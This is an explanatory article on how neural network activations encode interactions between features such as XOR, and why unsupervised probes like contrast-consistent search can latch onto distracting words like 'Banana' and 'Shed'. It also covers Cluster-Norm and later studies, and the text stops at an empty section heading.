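# How neural networks encode interactions between concepts, and whether linear probes recover them

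## What an interaction between two features is, and what a linear probe can read

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation, and in a language model, each layer produces one for every position in the text. The list has a fixed length (4,096 numbers in the language model Mistral 7B), so one can treat an activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Interpretability researchers try to determine what information about the input activations carry and how they encode it.

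A feature is a property of the input, usually one with two values, coded +1 and -1. In a language model that processes film reviews, feature a might be +1 if the review is positive and -1 if it is negative. Feature b might be +1 if the prompt ends in a random word unrelated to the review, such as "Banana", and -1 if it does not. An activation may carry information about a and about b, and it may also carry information about their combination, such as whether exactly one of them is +1. This combination is called exclusive or (XOR). Two features interact when the effect of one on the activation depends on the value of the other.

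Researchers usually look for such information with a linear probe, a classifier they train on the network's activations without changing the network itself. The probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation h by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold, that is, if w·h + c > 0. This divides the activation space with a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The probe's accuracy is meaningful only on inputs it wasn't trained on. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on 100 images each. Every probe separated its training images perfectly, because the activations had far more coordinates than there were images, but average accuracy on new images was 81%.

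Researchers keep probes this simple on purpose. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) points out that a more flexible classifier can succeed because of its own learning capacity, in which case its success reveals little about the activations. For example, a probe that can multiply coordinates can find a and b separately and compute their product itself, even if the network never combined them. A linear probe cannot multiply, so any product it reads was already in the activations.

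### Main effects and the interaction term

Average the activations of all inputs that share the same values of a and b, and write m(a, b) for the result. There are four such averages, and one can always write them as

m(a, b) = μ + aα + bβ + abγ

where μ, α, β and γ are vectors of the same length as an activation. The equation assumes nothing about the network. It trades four vectors for four others, each of them a signed average of the originals:

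- μ = [m(+,+) + m(+,-) + m(-,+) + m(-,-)] / 4
- α = [m(+,+) + m(+,-) - m(-,+) - m(-,-)] / 4
- β = [m(+,+) - m(+,-) + m(-,+) - m(-,-)] / 4
- γ = [m(+,+) - m(+,-) - m(-,+) + m(-,-)] / 4

The vector μ is the overall mean. The term aα is the main effect of sentiment, the part of the activation that shifts with the review's sentiment by the same amount whether or not the word is there, and bβ is the main effect of the word. The last term, abγ, is the interaction. Going from a negative to a positive review moves the average activation by 2(α + γ) when the word is present and by 2(α - γ) when it is absent. If this raises one coordinate by 3 in prompts that end in Banana and by 1 in the rest, then α is 1 and γ is 1/2 in that coordinate.

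Both the vocabulary and the link with XOR come from statistics. The product ab is +1 when the features agree and -1 when they differ, so XOR in this coding is -ab. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) states that a pure interaction effect between two Boolean variables is exactly a weighted XOR.

If γ is zero, the four averages are the corners of a parallelogram with sides 2α and 2β. Its diagonals, which join (+,+) to (-,-) and (+,-) to (-,+), cross at μ. Theorists often start from this purely additive case. For example, the toy geometries in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) give each concept a fixed direction at right angles to the others.

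When γ points out of the plane of α and β, the midpoint of the first diagonal moves to μ + γ and the midpoint of the second to μ - γ, so the diagonals no longer cross. The four points become the corners of a tetrahedron instead of lying in one plane. Folding a sheet of paper along one diagonal has the same effect on its corners.

### Which combinations a probe can read

A yes/no function of two features assigns yes or no to each of the four combinations of their values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. Assume for now that the activations lie in tight clusters around the four averages. A linear probe can then read the following:

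| Functions | How many | Parallelogram | Tetrahedron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes, always no | 2 | readable | readable |
| a, not a, b, not b | 4 | readable | readable |
| Yes for exactly one combination (AND and three others) | 4 | readable | readable |
| No for exactly one combination (OR and three others) | 4 | readable | readable |
| XOR and its complement, "a equals b" | 2 | not readable | readable |

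When the four combinations of a and b form a parallelogram, the network needs to encode only a and b for a linear probe to read AND and OR. The sum a + b is 2 when both features are present, 0 when one is, and -2 when neither is. A threshold at 1 gives AND, and a threshold at -1 gives OR. This works because a straight line can always separate one corner of a parallelogram from the other three.

XOR would require a line with two opposite corners on one side and the other two on the other, and no such line exists. Both diagonals have the midpoint μ, so any weighted sum of coordinates has the same average over the ends of one diagonal as over the ends of the other. The sum therefore cannot be above the threshold at both ends of one diagonal and below it at both ends of the other.

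In the tetrahedron case, a linear probe can read ab. None of α, β and γ is a weighted sum of the other two, so there is a weight vector w whose dot products with α, β and γ are 0, 0 and 1, respectively. The score w·(m - μ) is then exactly ab. A linear probe can also read every other yes/no function of the two features. Each has the form p + qa + rb + sab, so we can choose w to make the three dot products q, r and s, and set the threshold to match p. For example, AND, coded +1 for yes and -1 for no, is -1/2 + a/2 + b/2 + ab/2.

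If γ lies in the plane of α and β instead of adding a dimension, the four points stay in a plane and the count stays at 14. A short γ in that plane only distorts the parallelogram, and the probe still can't read XOR. A long one can make XOR readable, but the probe then loses another function. With γ = α + β, for example, the point for (-,-) falls inside the triangle formed by the other three, so the probe can no longer read OR.

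If the four combinations of two features are equally common, a linear probe can score 75% on XOR even though XOR is absent from the flat picture. A probe for OR achieves this, because OR and XOR give different answers only when both features are present. No linear probe can do better on tight clusters at the corners of a parallelogram, since it would have to classify all four correctly, which is impossible. Only a score above 75% is therefore evidence of an interaction. When the combinations are not equally common, the baseline is one minus the share of the rarest combination.

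A trained linear probe often scores below the 75% baseline. Lee and Kondor mapped pairs of +1/-1 inputs into 64 dimensions with a random additive map, which leaves γ at zero, and trained probes to tell whether the two inputs were equal. The linear probe scored 50.1%, about chance, while a quadratic probe scored 100%. The gap between 50% and 75% comes from the training method. Logistic regression minimises a smooth, convex penalty, whereas the baseline comes from minimising the number of errors. On a balanced parallelogram, tilting the boundary to suit one corner never lowers the penalty there enough to offset the increase at the others, so the best solution has all its weights at zero. An accuracy between 50% and 75% is therefore compatible with no interaction.

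The same authors ran a related test on Pythia, a family of open language models. They fed the models sentences of the form "A is true. B is false. C is true.", trained a linear probe for the truth of each letter, and then tried to compute combinations from the probes' scores. At every layer they tested in two models of different sizes, a weighted sum of scores was enough for AND, but XOR needed a product of scores. This shows what the scores contain, but not whether the full activations have a separate direction for XOR, because reducing an activation to a few probe scores discards most of what γ might have contributed.

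The table also depends on the clusters being tight. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, each spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and that a means "the first exceeds one half" and b means "the second exceeds one half". A linear probe can read either feature perfectly. But AND is true in one quarter of the square, and no straight line separates that quarter from the rest; the best line misclassifies one point in twelve. Real activations lie somewhere between this case and four sharp points, so the claim that a probe can read AND whenever it can read both features holds only to the extent that the clusters are far apart relative to their spread.

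### How a single neuron creates an interaction

Adding vectors and multiplying them by fixed matrices can never produce an ab term out of separate a and b terms. The non-linear parts of a network can. The commonest such part is the ReLU neuron, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Give one the sum of the two features, and for inputs of +1 and -1 the following identity holds:

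ReLU(a + b) = 1/2 + a/2 + b/2 + ab/2

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | ReLU(2) = 2 | 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 |
| +1 | -1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1/2 + 1/2 - 1/2 - 1/2 = 0 |
| -1 | +1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1/2 - 1/2 + 1/2 - 1/2 = 0 |
| -1 | -1 | ReLU(-2) = 0 | 1/2 - 1/2 - 1/2 + 1/2 = 0 |

This neuron is an AND detector: it is active only for positive reviews followed by the word. Its output contains the product ab with coefficient 1/2, even though the neuron does not compute XOR. If the network writes that output into the activation along some vector v, this adds v/2 to γ. A probe with access to a, b and this neuron can recover XOR exactly, as 1 + a + b - 2·ReLU(a + b). A network that computes AND for another purpose therefore also makes XOR readable.

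Nor does the effect depend on finely chosen weights. For a neuron that computes ReLU(pa + qb + c), the coefficient of ab works out as

[max(|c|, |p + q|) - max(|c|, |p - q|)] / 4

The interaction vanishes only when one of the features has zero weight (p or q is zero) or when the constant c is so large, positive or negative, that the neuron is on for all four combinations or off for all four. Every other ReLU neuron that receives both features creates some interaction between them. Several neurons can cancel one another's contributions, but only if they are arranged to do so.

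Two neurons are enough for a linear probe to read XOR without also being given a and b. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a two-neuron layer that maps both inputs for which XOR is false to a single point, so a straight line can separate them from the other two. Because a and b both differ between the merged inputs, neither can be fully read from that layer.

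### Readable, salient, used

Three claims about a combination of features are easy to confuse: that a probe can read it, that it accounts for much of the variation in the activations, and that the network uses it to produce its output.

High probe accuracy is the evidence for readability, but it can mislead. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected images that a first probe had wrongly classified as containing an object, and trained a second probe on those images alone, labelled as if they contained the object. Although it was trained on no true examples of the object, the second probe still averaged 74% on the original task, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. Both had learned things that tend to appear with the object, such as typical backgrounds. A probe for "positive review XOR word" could likewise succeed by detecting a third property that happens to correlate with the combination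 in the data.

The salience of a main effect or an interaction depends on the length of its vector. If the four combinations are equally common, the variance of the four averages around μ is |α|² + |β|² + |γ|², with one term for each main effect and one for the interaction. An interaction vector a tenth as long as α contributes a hundredth as much variance, but a probe can still read it perfectly if the activations scatter little in that direction. The shorter γ is, the larger the weights the probe needs to read it. In the small network that *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses, the largest weight is 4 in the readout of a single feature and 40/3 in the readout of XOR. Most training methods penalise large weights, so when a single feature and an interaction would both fit the training data, a probe is more likely to learn the single feature.

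Because of that tilt, a sentiment probe trained only on prompts without the random word can do worse on prompts with it. In prompts without the word, positive and negative reviews differ by a multiple of α - γ, and the probe will tend to pick up that direction. In prompts with the word, the difference is along α + γ. If γ were perpendicular to α and equally long, these two directions would also be perpendicular, and the probe would be useless on prompts with the word. If γ is much shorter than α, the probe works almost as well on those prompts.

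Probing alone cannot show whether the network uses a combination. The standard way to test this is to intervene on the network. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find a feature's direction, removed that direction from the activations and measured the change in the model's performance. A probe can read information that the network makes almost no use of. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which internal components contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the model's output. Disabling the components that fed only the probe made its score collapse, but changed none of the generated answers in three of the four sets of results and a quarter of them in the fourth. Disabling the components that fed only the output changed every answer and left the probe's score nearly intact.

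### The linear representation hypothesis

The use of linear probes rests on the conjecture that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Most researchers now know this conjecture in the form given by *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022). Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them do. Smith regarded the weak form as well supported and the strong form as speculative, partly because a network's behavior may reflect knowledge that the network doesn't represent explicitly. For example, Smith argued that a chess program can account for how knights move by combining many heuristics, with no single direction representing the rule.

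Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, find problems with both forms of the hypothesis. The strong form has concrete counterexamples. For example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use those circles to do calendar arithmetic. A circle spans two dimensions, so no single direction captures it. Hardly anything could refute the weak form, because it claims only that some features are directions, and any feature that isn't one can be treated as an exception.

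When features interact, it may be unclear what the features are. Engels and colleagues call a multidimensional representation reducible if it splits into simpler features that are independent or never occur together, and they cite the case where each of several mutually exclusive values has its own axis. A tetrahedron with equal edges fits this case. One can treat it as two features and their interaction, or as four mutually exclusive features ("positive review with the word", "positive review without it" and so on) with no interaction. Both descriptions apply to the same points, so choosing between them doesn't change any probe's accuracy.

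Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, divide the hypothesis into linear representation, which means that features enter the activation as a sum of vectors, and linear accessibility, which means that a linear readout can recover them. The parallelogram satisfies both conditions for a and b, but a linear readout cannot recover their XOR. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a linear representation should specify the model, the location in the model, the feature, the data and the tolerated error, and should say whether the claim is about what information the activations contain or about how the network uses that information. For the film reviews, a claim of the first kind would be that a linear probe at a given layer, over a given set of prompts, classifies "positive XOR Banana" with an accuracy well above 75%. Supporting a claim of the second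 kind would require intervening on γ and finding a matching change in the output.

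## Film-review sentiment and the words Banana and Shed

A linear probe normally learns from labelled examples, but for some questions nobody can supply reliable labels. For example, a language model that imitates human text may repeat common misconceptions, and human raters cannot correct errors they don't recognise. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train a probe for truth without labels. CCS uses only interaction terms, so an interaction that nobody was looking for can determine its result, as happened when another group added the words "Banana" and "Shed" to its prompts.

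### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts from questions with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. For each question, the researcher writes a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer at the end. Exactly one of them is true. The researcher runs the network on both texts and records the activation at the last position of each, x⁺ for the text ending in "positive" and x⁻ for the text ending in "negative".

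These two activations differ partly because the texts end in different words and partly because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the ending, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of all the x⁺ from every x⁺, and the mean of all the x⁻ from every x⁻. They also rescale the activations, but report that the method works without this step.

The probe then turns each centred activation into a number between 0 and 1, p(x) = σ(w·x + c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). One can think of p(x) as the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts w and c to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all questions:

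- consistency loss: [p(x⁺) - (1 - p(x⁻))]²
- confidence loss: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition but be uninformative. The confidence loss for such a probe is 0.25 per question, and it is zero only when one of the two outputs is 0.

CCS averages the two outputs into [p(x⁺) + 1 - p(x⁻)]/2 and predicts "positive" if the result is above 0.5. Training doesn't determine which side of the boundary stands for "positive", so Burns and colleagues scored both assignments and kept the better one, which means accuracy cannot fall below 50%.

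They also tried a simpler method without a consistency loss. It takes the difference x⁺ - x⁻ for each question, uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most, and classifies each question by which side of zero it falls on along that direction. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS scored 71.2% and the PCA method 70.1%. The models' own answers scored 67.2% after calibration, and logistic regression with labels scored 83.7%. PCA did almost as well as CCS while ignoring consistency, so most of CCS's success must have come from the contrast pairs and the centring.

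### Adding an irrelevant word

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, examined what these methods find when the prompts contain another two-valued feature. Each prompt gave a film review from the IMDb dataset and then stated its sentiment. They added a full stop and the word "Banana" to the end of the prompts for a random half of the reviews, and a full stop and "Shed" for the other half. Both texts in a contrast pair received the same word.

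They ran the experiment on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on the smaller T5-11B, and on T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B with additional training to follow instructions. They used 50 random seeds for each method. For CCS, each seed gives a different set of starting weights.

With the ordinary prompts, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews' sentiment well on Chinchilla. With Banana or Shed added, their accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means, which clusters the differences x⁺ - x⁻ into two groups, separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts instead. Many, but not all, of the 50 CCS probes classified the word with 100% accuracy.

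The outcome depended on the task and the model. On DBpedia, where the model chooses between two topics for a text, PCA and k-means still found the correct answer on Chinchilla, because the differences varied more with the answer than with the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the word than the other models, though some of its CCS probes also found the word.

The activations still encoded the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues could recover it with logistic regression trained on labels, but they measured accuracy only on the training data. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) provided stronger evidence in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, where they repeated the experiment on Mistral 7B and measured 94% accuracy on held-out reviews.

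Real datasets rarely contain anything as odd as a stray "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more realistic distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews, then gave her opinion of the review as positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion, and CCS did so more consistently than it had detected the random word. On T5-FLAN-XXL, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

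Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that a probe that detects whether the word in Alice's sentence matches the appended answer would produce the same results, so the probes in the Alice experiment may not have represented an opinion.

### What the theorem proves

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the CCS loss does not favour truth over any other two-valued property of the questions. Their Theorem 1 takes an arbitrary function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It states that the probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 - h has the lowest possible loss, and that the resulting classifier returns h. The proof consists of substituting these outputs into the formulas:

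- consistency loss: [h - (1 - (1 - h))]² = (h - h)² = 0
- confidence loss: min{h, 1 - h}² = 0, because either h or 1 - h is 0
- classifier: [h + 1 - (1 - h)]/2 = h

Both losses are squares, so neither can be negative. The function h could be 1 for Banana and 0 for Shed, or it could be the result of a coin toss for each question.

Theorem 2 extends this to imperfect probes. Any probe can be changed to give the same answers as any other classifier, at exactly the same loss, by replacing each of its two outputs p with 1 - p on every question where the probe and classifier disagree. For this theorem and their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used a confidence loss that treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike, because the original version favours low outputs for no good reason.

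The theorems refute one argument for CCS, that a probe with a low loss has probably found truth because few other features satisfy the same consistency condition. They do not show that a linear probe can produce the outputs they describe from a real network's activations, which would have to vary with h in a suitable way along some direction. The theorems also don't show which of the many low-loss probes training will reach, which is partly why Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments.

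### How a probe can find a word that both texts contain

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, was puzzled that many CCS probes perfectly classified whether a prompt ended in "Banana" or "Shed", because training should avoid such probes. Both texts in a contrast pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" outputs 1 for both texts of a Banana prompt and 0 for both texts of a Shed prompt. Its consistency loss is therefore 1 on every question, while a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a total loss of only 0.25.

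Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the probe detects the XOR of the word and the appended answer, and that centring leaves this combination in place. The division into main effects and interactions makes his answer precise. Let h be +1 for Banana and -1 for Shed, let s be +1 for a positive review and -1 for a negative one, and let v be +1 if the appended answer is "positive" and -1 if it is "negative". The average activation for each combination is then

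m(h, s, v) = μ + hη + sκ + vν + hvγ + svδ

where η, κ and ν are the main effects of the word, the sentiment and the answer. The vector γ is the interaction of the word with the answer, and δ is the interaction of the sentiment with the answer. A complete formula would also contain a term in hs, which cancels later in the same way as the main effects, and a term in hsv, which we can assume to be zero for now.

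A text is true if the review and the appended answer are both positive or both negative, so in this coding truth is the product sv. The feature that Burns and colleagues wanted to find is therefore an interaction, and δ is its vector.

If the values of h and s are balanced and independent, the mean of all the x⁺ is μ + ν and the mean of all the x⁻ is μ - ν. Centring subtracts these means, which removes the main effect of the answer but not its interactions. It leaves

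- x⁺ = hη + sκ + (hγ + sδ)
- x⁻ = hη + sκ - (hγ + sδ)

The main effects of the word and the sentiment are the same in both halves, so they cancel in the difference:

x⁺ - x⁻ = 2(hγ + sδ)

PCA works directly on these differences, whose variance is 4|γ|² + 4|δ|². If γ and δ are perpendicular, the first principal component points along the longer of the two, so PCA classifies questions by the word if γ is longer and by the sentiment if δ is longer.

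CCS's answers depend only on the difference, although CCS never computes it. The probe outputs σ(A + D) for x⁺ and σ(A - D) for x⁻, where A = w·(hη + sκ) + c and D = w·(hγ + sδ). The classifier answers "positive" when the output for x⁺ is larger, which happens exactly when D is positive, so A doesn't affect the answer. A does affect the consistency loss, which is zero only when A is zero, so training also discourages any weight on the main effects. Since D = h(w·γ) + s(w·δ), the classifier follows the word if |w·γ| is larger than |w·δ| and the sentiment if it is smaller, up to a fixed swap of the two answers.

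For a numerical example, suppose that activations have five coordinates, one for each effect, with the values (5h, 4s, 6v, 2hv, sv). The interaction of the word with the answer has length 2, and the interaction of the sentiment with the answer has length 1. Centring sets the third coordinate to zero and changes nothing else:

| Review | Word | x⁺ after centring | x⁻ after centring | x⁺ - x⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
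| positive | Banana | (5, 4, 0, 2, 1) | (5, 4, 0, -2, -1) | (0, 0, 0, 4, 2) |
| negative | Banana | (5, -4, 0, 2, -1) | (5, -4, 0, -2, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 4, -2) |
| positive | Shed | (-5, 4, 0, -2, 1) | (-5, 4, 0, 2, -1) | (0, 0, 0, -4, 2) |
| negative | Shed | (-5, -4, 0, -2, -1) | (-5, -4, 0, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 0, -4, -2) |

The differences vary most in the fourth coordinate, so PCA uses that one. PCA's answers match the word on every question and the sentiment on half of them. A CCS probe with a weight of 1 on the fourth coordinate has a loss of σ(-2)² ≈ 0.014 per question, compared with σ(-1)² ≈ 0.072 for the same weight on the fifth coordinate.

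Both losses approach zero as the weights grow, so the starting weights can influence which coordinate the probe uses. This fits the variation between seeds that Farquhar and colleagues saw. The formula does not explain why accuracy on sentiment stayed near chance even though many of their probes missed the word.

The differences do not depend on how strongly the activations encode the word on its own. If we change the 5 in the example to 500, every difference stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. In the formula, "prominent" must refer to the length of a feature's interaction with the appended answer, not the length of its main effect.

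Main effects cancel, so PCA's success in separating Banana from Shed is evidence that Chinchilla's activations contain an interaction between the word and the answer. Scaling complicates this slightly, because dividing a coordinate by its standard deviation in each half leaves some of the main effects in the difference if the two standard deviations differ. But they can differ only if the appended answer changes how the activations vary, which is also a kind of interaction.

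In the Alice experiment, computing such an interaction would clearly be useful to a language model, since matching words in a prompt help predict what comes next. It is less clear how the XOR of "Banana" and "positive" would be useful. A ReLU neuron that receives both features would usually create some interaction as a by-product. Shah suggested that a model might represent the XOR by default because doing so makes every yes/no function of the two features linearly readable, though he called this speculation. Marks thought it would be shocking if models did this in general, and then tested it on other pairs of features.

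### Why more centring by the answer does not help

Repeating the centring step would change nothing, because the means of both halves are already zero. A more thorough procedure could remove everything that depends on v, including the interactions, but it would delete svδ, which the probe is supposed to find, along with hvγ.

Each of the two terms is a two-valued property of the question multiplied by v and by a fixed vector, so the formula doesn't show which term is the truth and which is the distraction. By Theorem 1, the loss has the same ambiguity.

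Centring by the word as well as the answer would solve the problem. Among the Banana prompts, the mean of the x⁺ is μ + η + ν + γ, so subtracting it removes γ and leaves the sentiment terms. The same works for the Shed prompts. But the researcher would have to know that the word is a distraction and which word each prompt contains, and a dataset may have distracting features that no one has noticed.

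### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues tried to find the distraction automatically. Their method, Cluster-Norm, begins by averaging the two uncentred activations in each contrast pair. Every term that contains v cancels in this average, which leaves

(x⁺ + x⁻)/2 = μ + hη + sκ

They group these averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups of points without being told how many there are. Within each cluster, they centre and scale the x⁺ and the x⁻ separately, as in ordinary CCS, and train the probe on the result. If one cluster contains the Banana prompts and another the Shed prompts, this removes hγ. Before scaling, the differences in the numerical example become (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) for positive reviews and (0, 0, 0, 0, -2) for negative ones, so both PCA and CCS would recover the sentiment.

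The method raised accuracy on held-out reviews considerably in the random-word experiment. With Alice's opinion, only CCS benefited:

| Accuracy on sentiment, Mistral 7B | Ordinary centring | Cluster-Norm | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word, PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion, CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion, PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

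The random-word results match the formula's prediction, but the Alice results are harder to interpret. Laurito and colleagues attribute the improvement in CCS to the removal of Alice's opinion, but they also report that few CCS probes on Mistral 7B had followed her opinion in the first place. Most had scored near chance on sentiment, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. Cluster-Norm usually helped on the other five models too, though less with Alice than with the random words. On Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, it lowered accuracy in the Alice experiment.

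Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, in which the prompt contained examples of Alice deliberately misclassifying texts about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half the CCS probes misclassified companies as she did. On Mistral 7B, nearly all of them gave the correct topic, even though the examples reduced the model's accuracy on companies from 96% to 39%. Alice's behaviour thus strongly influenced the model's output but did not dominate the differences that the probes used. Laurito and colleagues suspect that the discrepancy comes from model size, since Mistral 7B has about a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters.

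The same algebra shows several ways Cluster-Norm can fail. The clusters depend on η, the main effect of the distraction, while the harm comes from γ, its interaction with the answer. The two vectors can have very different lengths. If η is short, the averages of the Banana and Shed prompts are close together, each cluster contains both kinds of prompt, and most of γ remains after centring.

Clustering may also separate positive reviews from negative ones. Laurito and colleagues say that their method relies on the averages containing no information about the knowledge they want to extract. They think this holds in practice, but say it needs further study. The assumption holds for sv, which changes sign between the two halves and cancels. But the review is the same in both halves, so its sentiment remains in the averages as sκ. If κ is long enough for each cluster to contain reviews of only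 one sentiment, s is constant within the cluster and centring also removes sδ. A small cluster can also contain only one sentiment by chance. Laurito and colleagues allowed clusters of as few as five pairs, and five randomly chosen reviews from a balanced set all have the same sentiment about one time in sixteen.

The hsv term that the formula left out could cause another failure. If its vector is ζ, Cluster-Norm turns the differences into 2s(δ + hζ), matching the remainder Laurito and colleagues derive in their own notation. If ζ is longer than δ and perpendicular to it, PCA will recover hs, which is positive when the word and the sentiment have the same sign, and its accuracy on sentiment will be 50%.

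Finally, γ is still present in the test data, because Laurito and colleagues centred the test set in the ordinary way. They wanted the probe to work on inputs that belong to none of the original clusters. A probe with its weights along δ still classifies sentiment correctly if γ is perpendicular to δ. But if γ is twice as long as δ, as in the example, and the angle between them is less than 60° or more than 120°, then |w·γ| exceeds |w·δ| and the probe classifies by the word instead of the sentiment. A CCS probe also starts with random weights, which may point partly along γ, and if Cluster-Norm has removed γ from the training data, training does not remove that component.

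### Unsupervised probing in 2026

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study involving researchers at Anthropic, tested CCS, PCA and several newer methods under less favourable conditions. Most of the experiments used the language model Llama 3.1 8B. One dataset pairs a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. The prompt contains the claim that the first solution is better, and the appended answer is "True" or "False".

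They then added a distraction unrelated to which solution was correct. In one version, they wrote in the prompt that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation marks to one of the solutions changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense of one solution changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer is the most salient of the three features. They infer this from the drop in accuracy and did not measure salience separately. For the probes, one could measure it as the length of γ for each feature.

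The problem also arose with features that occur naturally in the data. The LIAR dataset labels political statements for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the predictions of almost every method agreed more closely with the political leaning label than with the correctness label, including those of methods that use no probe and rely on the model's own answers. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many PCA directions, but these did not solve the problem on a dataset of online comments, where toxicity was the competing feature and the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

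Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve on ordinary centring for either CCS or PCA when the prompt contained the professor's answer. This is one test on one dataset, but the professor's answer is exactly the kind of distraction the method should remove. A possible explanation is that the professor's agreement with the first solution has a small main effect and a large interaction. Detecting this agreement requires comparing numbers that change from problem to problem, so it may not form clear clusters in the averages. Canavan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

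Another of their experiments conflicts with the simple formula. Each prompt contained a single solution, and they varied the share of correct solutions in the training set. If all solutions are incorrect, s is always -1, so the mean of the x⁺ contains -δ and centring removes the truth signal along with the appended answer. The same should happen, with the sign reversed, if all solutions are correct. CCS and PCA did perform significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct, but when all were incorrect they performed about as well as on balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising. The formula assumes that δ is the same for every question. One possible explanation is that the activations encode falsehood more strongly for some incorrect solutions than for others, and centring would not remove that variation.

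Performance was also poor on a task closer to practical use, distinguishing safe from malicious sequences of computer commands. The companion post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) attributes the low scores on balanced data partly to salient features unrelated to truth, such as answer length.

As one remedy, Canavan and colleagues tried adding labels from an easier task, such as judging whether one number is larger than another. These labels can indicate which interaction the probe should read, provided that truth has a similar direction in both tasks. Combining them with CCS or with ensembles sometimes improved the results, but no method was reliable across all the tests. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real applications. People would use these methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check against,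 and a probe that reads hγ can achieve the same low loss as one that reads sδ.

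## Probing Llama 2 for combinations it has no evident use for

Shah's explanation of the Banana probes requires a language model to encode the XOR of a random word and the appended answer, a combination with no obvious use. Marks found this so implausible that in January 2024 he ran experiments on another model, Llama 2 13B, to refute it, but the results supported Shah's explanation.

### The claim about arbitrary XORs

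Marks made the strongest version of the claim, that whenever a linear probe can read two features from a language model's activations, a linear probe can also read their XOR, even if computing it is of no use to the model. For example, if one layer encodes whether a text is positive and whether it is about soccer, a later layer would encode whether exactly one of these is true. Shah had made the claim only for the Banana prompts. He guessed that the same pattern occurs elsewhere but expected exceptions, such as cases where a model does not have a third dimension available for two features.

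Marks disbelieved this partly because linear probes often work on data unlike their training data. But if γ is perpendicular to α and equally long, a probe for a trained under one value of b is useless under the other. Training and test data nearly always differ in some feature, so such interactions would make probes fail constantly.

Shah replied that this argument holds only if the two vectors are equally long. The gap between the probe's scores for a = +1 and a = -1 is proportional to |α|² + |γ|² under the training condition and to |α|² - |γ|² under the other condition. If α is twice as long as γ, the gap shrinks from 5 to 3 in units of |γ|². The probe still classifies every input correctly if the clusters are tight and β is perpendicular to both α and γ.

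Marks also objected to the number of combinations. If a probe can read a XOR b, then this XOR is itself a feature, and combining it with c gives the XOR of all three. Repeating this process with ten features gives 1,013 combinations of two or more, and with a hundred features it gives about 10³⁰.

A reader of Marks's results used a theorem by Forster to show that linear probes need roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions or more to read every XOR of n features perfectly on all 2ⁿ combinations of their values. An activation in Llama 2 13B has 5,120 dimensions, which is enough for at most 24 features. The model therefore can't encode every XOR of a larger set of independently varying features in a form that linear probes can read perfectly, but it could still do so for most pairs.

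### The city statements

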